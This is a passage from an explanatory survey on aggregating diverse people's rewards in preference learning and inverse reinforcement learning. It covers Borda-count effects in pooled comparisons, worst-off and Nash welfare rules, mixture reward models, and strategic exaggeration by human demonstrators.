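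Maximum-entropy methods usually assume everyone is equally consistent, so they infer larger reward weights for a driver who chooses reliably than for an erratic driver with the same tastes. The reliable driver then has more influence when the rewards are summed, which may be hard to justify if the erratic driver is just tired or unfamiliar with the roads.

Nash welfare gives the same answer if we double someone's rewards, but its answer depends on what counts as zero. If we added 10 points to the scenery drivers' reward for every route, their behaviour wouldn't change, and neither would the route with the highest sum. But both Nash welfare and the worst-off rule would then send the bus along the fast route every day, because the scenery drivers would seem well off whichever route it took.

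A common remedy is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Hall and colleagues object that irrelevant options can then change the decision. Suppose the two types are equally common, so the compromise beats the fast route by 0.6 to 0.5 after rescaling. Then an ugly industrial road opens, with scores of (0, −1). Nobody wants to use it, but it doubles the range of the scenery drivers' rewards, so each of their other preferences counts for half as much. The fast route now wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

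Scaling everyone's weights to the same length, as in the heart-transplant work, avoids that problem but requires another arbitrary choice. A person who cares equally about two features gets a weight of 0.71 on each. If we instead made everyone's weights add up to one, the same person would get 0.5 on each and lose influence relative to someone who cares about only one feature.

Alamdari and colleagues use ranks instead of reward scales. Listing every policy is impractical, so they define a policy's rank for each person as the share of all possible occupancy measures that the person likes less. One of their rules adds up these ranks, based on the Borda count used in some elections. With another, they look for a policy that ranks highly for everyone, and this rule did especially well on fairness in their experiments. But ranks don't show how strongly people feel, so a mild dislike can count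 as much as a desperate need.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Most of the direct evidence on single and multiple rewards comes from people's comparisons of language models' answers, not from demonstrations. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a model fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, the reward ranks the options by Borda count, given unlimited data covering all pairs equally. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

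One example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 10 points to the other 20%, its average value is 1.2 points. But most comparisons favor responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled comparisons can also favour an option that nobody likes much. In its example, one type of reader gives a long summary 4 points, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. A second type swaps the scores for the long and short summaries. A third type gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries average 1.33 points each, and the medium one averages 1. But readers prefer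 the medium summary to each alternative 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count.

The Borda result doesn't apply to demonstrations. When people choose once from a fixed set of routes, a fully flexible reward fitted to everyone's choices ranks the routes by how often people take them, as in an election where everyone votes for one favourite. Fitting a linear reward instead matches the average features of the routes people take.

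Pooled rankings depend on the available options in both cases. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Demonstrations show the same kind of instability, since the pooled weights depend on whether the compromise route was open.

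Shirali and colleagues also proved that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the option with the highest average reward, even with unlimited data. The same is true of demonstrations when each person contributes only one anonymous choice. For example, the two mixed populations of walkers that produced the same traffic past the puddle have average weights of 0 and 0.66, so the sum of rewards favours the right-hand side only in the second population. Linking several choices to each person can solve this problem for demonstrations, and Shirali and colleagues also use linked comparisons to improve their estimates.

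Their most surprising positive result uses agreement. Suppose one person of each type compares options $a$ and $b$, and $\Delta_u$ is how much more $a$ is worth to type $u$. Under the exponential formula, each person is $e^{\Delta_u}$ times as likely to choose $a$ as $b$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } a)}{P(\text{all choose } b)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

The unanimous cases therefore reveal the sum of everyone's rewards. The same calculation works for demonstrations if one driver of each type makes the same trip. Suppose the compromise is worth 2 points less than the fast route to a speed driver and 3 points more to a scenery driver. When both drivers choose the same one of these two routes, they choose the compromise 2.7 times as often as the fast route.

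Shirali and colleagues tested this on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Learning from unanimous answers raised the learned reward's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. For a policy trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the method wastes data because it discards every disagreement. They proved that with more than three types, any such direct method must discard every disagreement to find the right policy. They suggest learning a reward for each type and averaging them, which is also the natural approach with demonstrations.

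### Should the worst-off decide?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present an impossibility result for a single reward. If $\phi$ is the list of weights fitted to everyone's comparisons and $\phi_u$ is the right list for group $u$, then

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how far its choices stand out from other groups', and $D$ limits the size of the features. The error is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

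A similar result holds for demonstrations. With two groups, the pooled fit matches the population's average features, so its distance from group $u$'s averages is exactly $1-\eta_u$ times the distance between the groups. Neither result rules out using one reward for a joint decision, since the average reward also differs from what each group wants.

Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. When the groups were the same size, a single reward predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the reward predicted 71.6% of its choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

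Their remedy is to sort people into groups by expectation-maximisation, fit a reward to each group, and train one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In one test, this policy's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. The corresponding win rates were 56.0% and 52.0% for a policy trained on a single reward from equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% for one trained with a ten-to-one majority.

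The comparison with equal groups is probably the fairest, because the new method also appears to have learned from equal groups. The tests used only 50 prompts, so small differences may be noise. They also didn't include a policy trained on the average of the two recovered rewards, so the improvement may come from separating the groups rather than from protecting the worst-off.

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the worst-off rule. Comparisons reveal only differences between options, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its answers unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This rules out the worst-off rule and Nash welfare unless we have another way to measure how well off people are. The result doesn't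 remove the need for a common scale, because their model assumes that everyone is equally consistent.

The objection also applies to demonstrations. In a fixed environment, if we know how consistent each person is, all the rewards that explain a person's behaviour rank policies the same way and differ only by a constant added to every policy's total value. These constants can't change which policy has the highest sum across people, but they can change who seems worst off. A planner can still protect a minority for moral reasons, but needs more than a record of the minority's choices. Shirali and colleagues themselves accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

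### Reproducing the mix with a few rewards

To reflect the variety of people's views, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of weighted rewards whose rankings of answers divide in the same proportions as people's. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, rewards with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. A system can then show users several answers, let them choose a viewpoint, or pick one of the rewards at random each time.

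The set can be small even for a huge population. Suppose we pick $k$ people at random and use their rewards. If a share $p$ of the population prefers an option, the expected squared error in the sample's share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k},$$

so 25 rewards are enough to keep the average squared error to 0.01. The same reasoning applies to demonstrators' choices between two routes. In practice we don't know anyone's reward, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly matching set is computationally hard.

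They therefore built each set one reward at a time, fitting each new reward to the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, three of them with human judgements, sets of two to four rewards often matched the recorded splits better than any single reward that always picks one answer could. The gains levelled off at about six rewards. That single-reward baseline is fairly easy to beat, since a single reward can also predict a 70–30 split when used with the exponential formula.

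Many different sets of rewards can match the same splits, so the individual rewards needn't correspond to real groups. The splits between pairs also don't determine people's favourites. Suppose half of a town ranks the motorway first, the main road second and the coast road last, while the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison splits evenly, and nobody's favourite is the main road. If all six possible rankings were equally common, every comparison would still split evenly, but the main road would be the favourite of a third of the town. Demonstrations have an advantage because they show which road people choose when all three are open.

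### Letting the situation choose the reward

The right mixture may also depend on the situation. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues mention a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model such changes by letting the share of each type depend on the context $x$:

$$P(a \succ b\,|\,x) = \sum_k \rho_k(x)\, \frac{e^{r_k(x,a)}}{e^{r_k(x,a)} + e^{r_k(x,b)}}.$$

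The method learns several rewards from ordinary comparisons, then uses about 50 examples of each kind of context to learn which rewards to apply. The table shows how often different models predicted the preferred answer on two datasets.

| Model | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Mixture with fixed shares | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Mixture with shares that depend on context | 82.2% | 78.3% |

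On HelpSteer2, a fixed mixture was no better than a single reward, and adding context improved accuracy by only two percentage points. The large gain on RPR shrank when the models learned from a much bigger dataset instead: the single reward predicted 80.0% of choices and the context-dependent mixture 81.1%. The context labels also gave the mixture information that the single reward didn't have.

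In these datasets, the context specifies which quality matters, such as humour or factual accuracy, so the types are standards of judgement, not groups of people. The results suggest that context can help predict one driver's changing priorities, but they are little evidence about differences between drivers. Shen and colleagues also prove that a single reward will always have some error when groups disagree. This result doesn't apply directly to demonstrations, where a flexible single reward can exactly match the traffic on a fixed set of roads.

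### When people know their choices count

People may act differently if they know that their behaviour will influence a joint decision. They lose nothing by lying when they compare options, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that they can gain by it under the Borda count. A misleading demonstration usually leaves the demonstrator with a worse outcome, because they get the result of the choice they demonstrate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies how far this loss discourages people from misleading a robot that will later maximise the sum of their rewards. A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

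Drivers can sometimes exaggerate their preferences while giving up very little. Suppose the planner watches everyone drive on the original three routes and then chooses the bus route with the highest sum. Scenery drivers normally take the scenic route on 94.7% of trips. If they all took it on 99.7%, a model that assumes all drivers are equally consistent would double their weights, and the bus would switch from the fast route to the compromise. Even if these drivers had good reasons, unseen by the planner, for taking other routes on the remaining 5.3% of trips, ignoring those reasons would lose them less than 0.06 points per recorded trip. They would gain 3 points on every bus ride, so driving honestly would be better for them only if they made more than 50 recorded trips for each ride.
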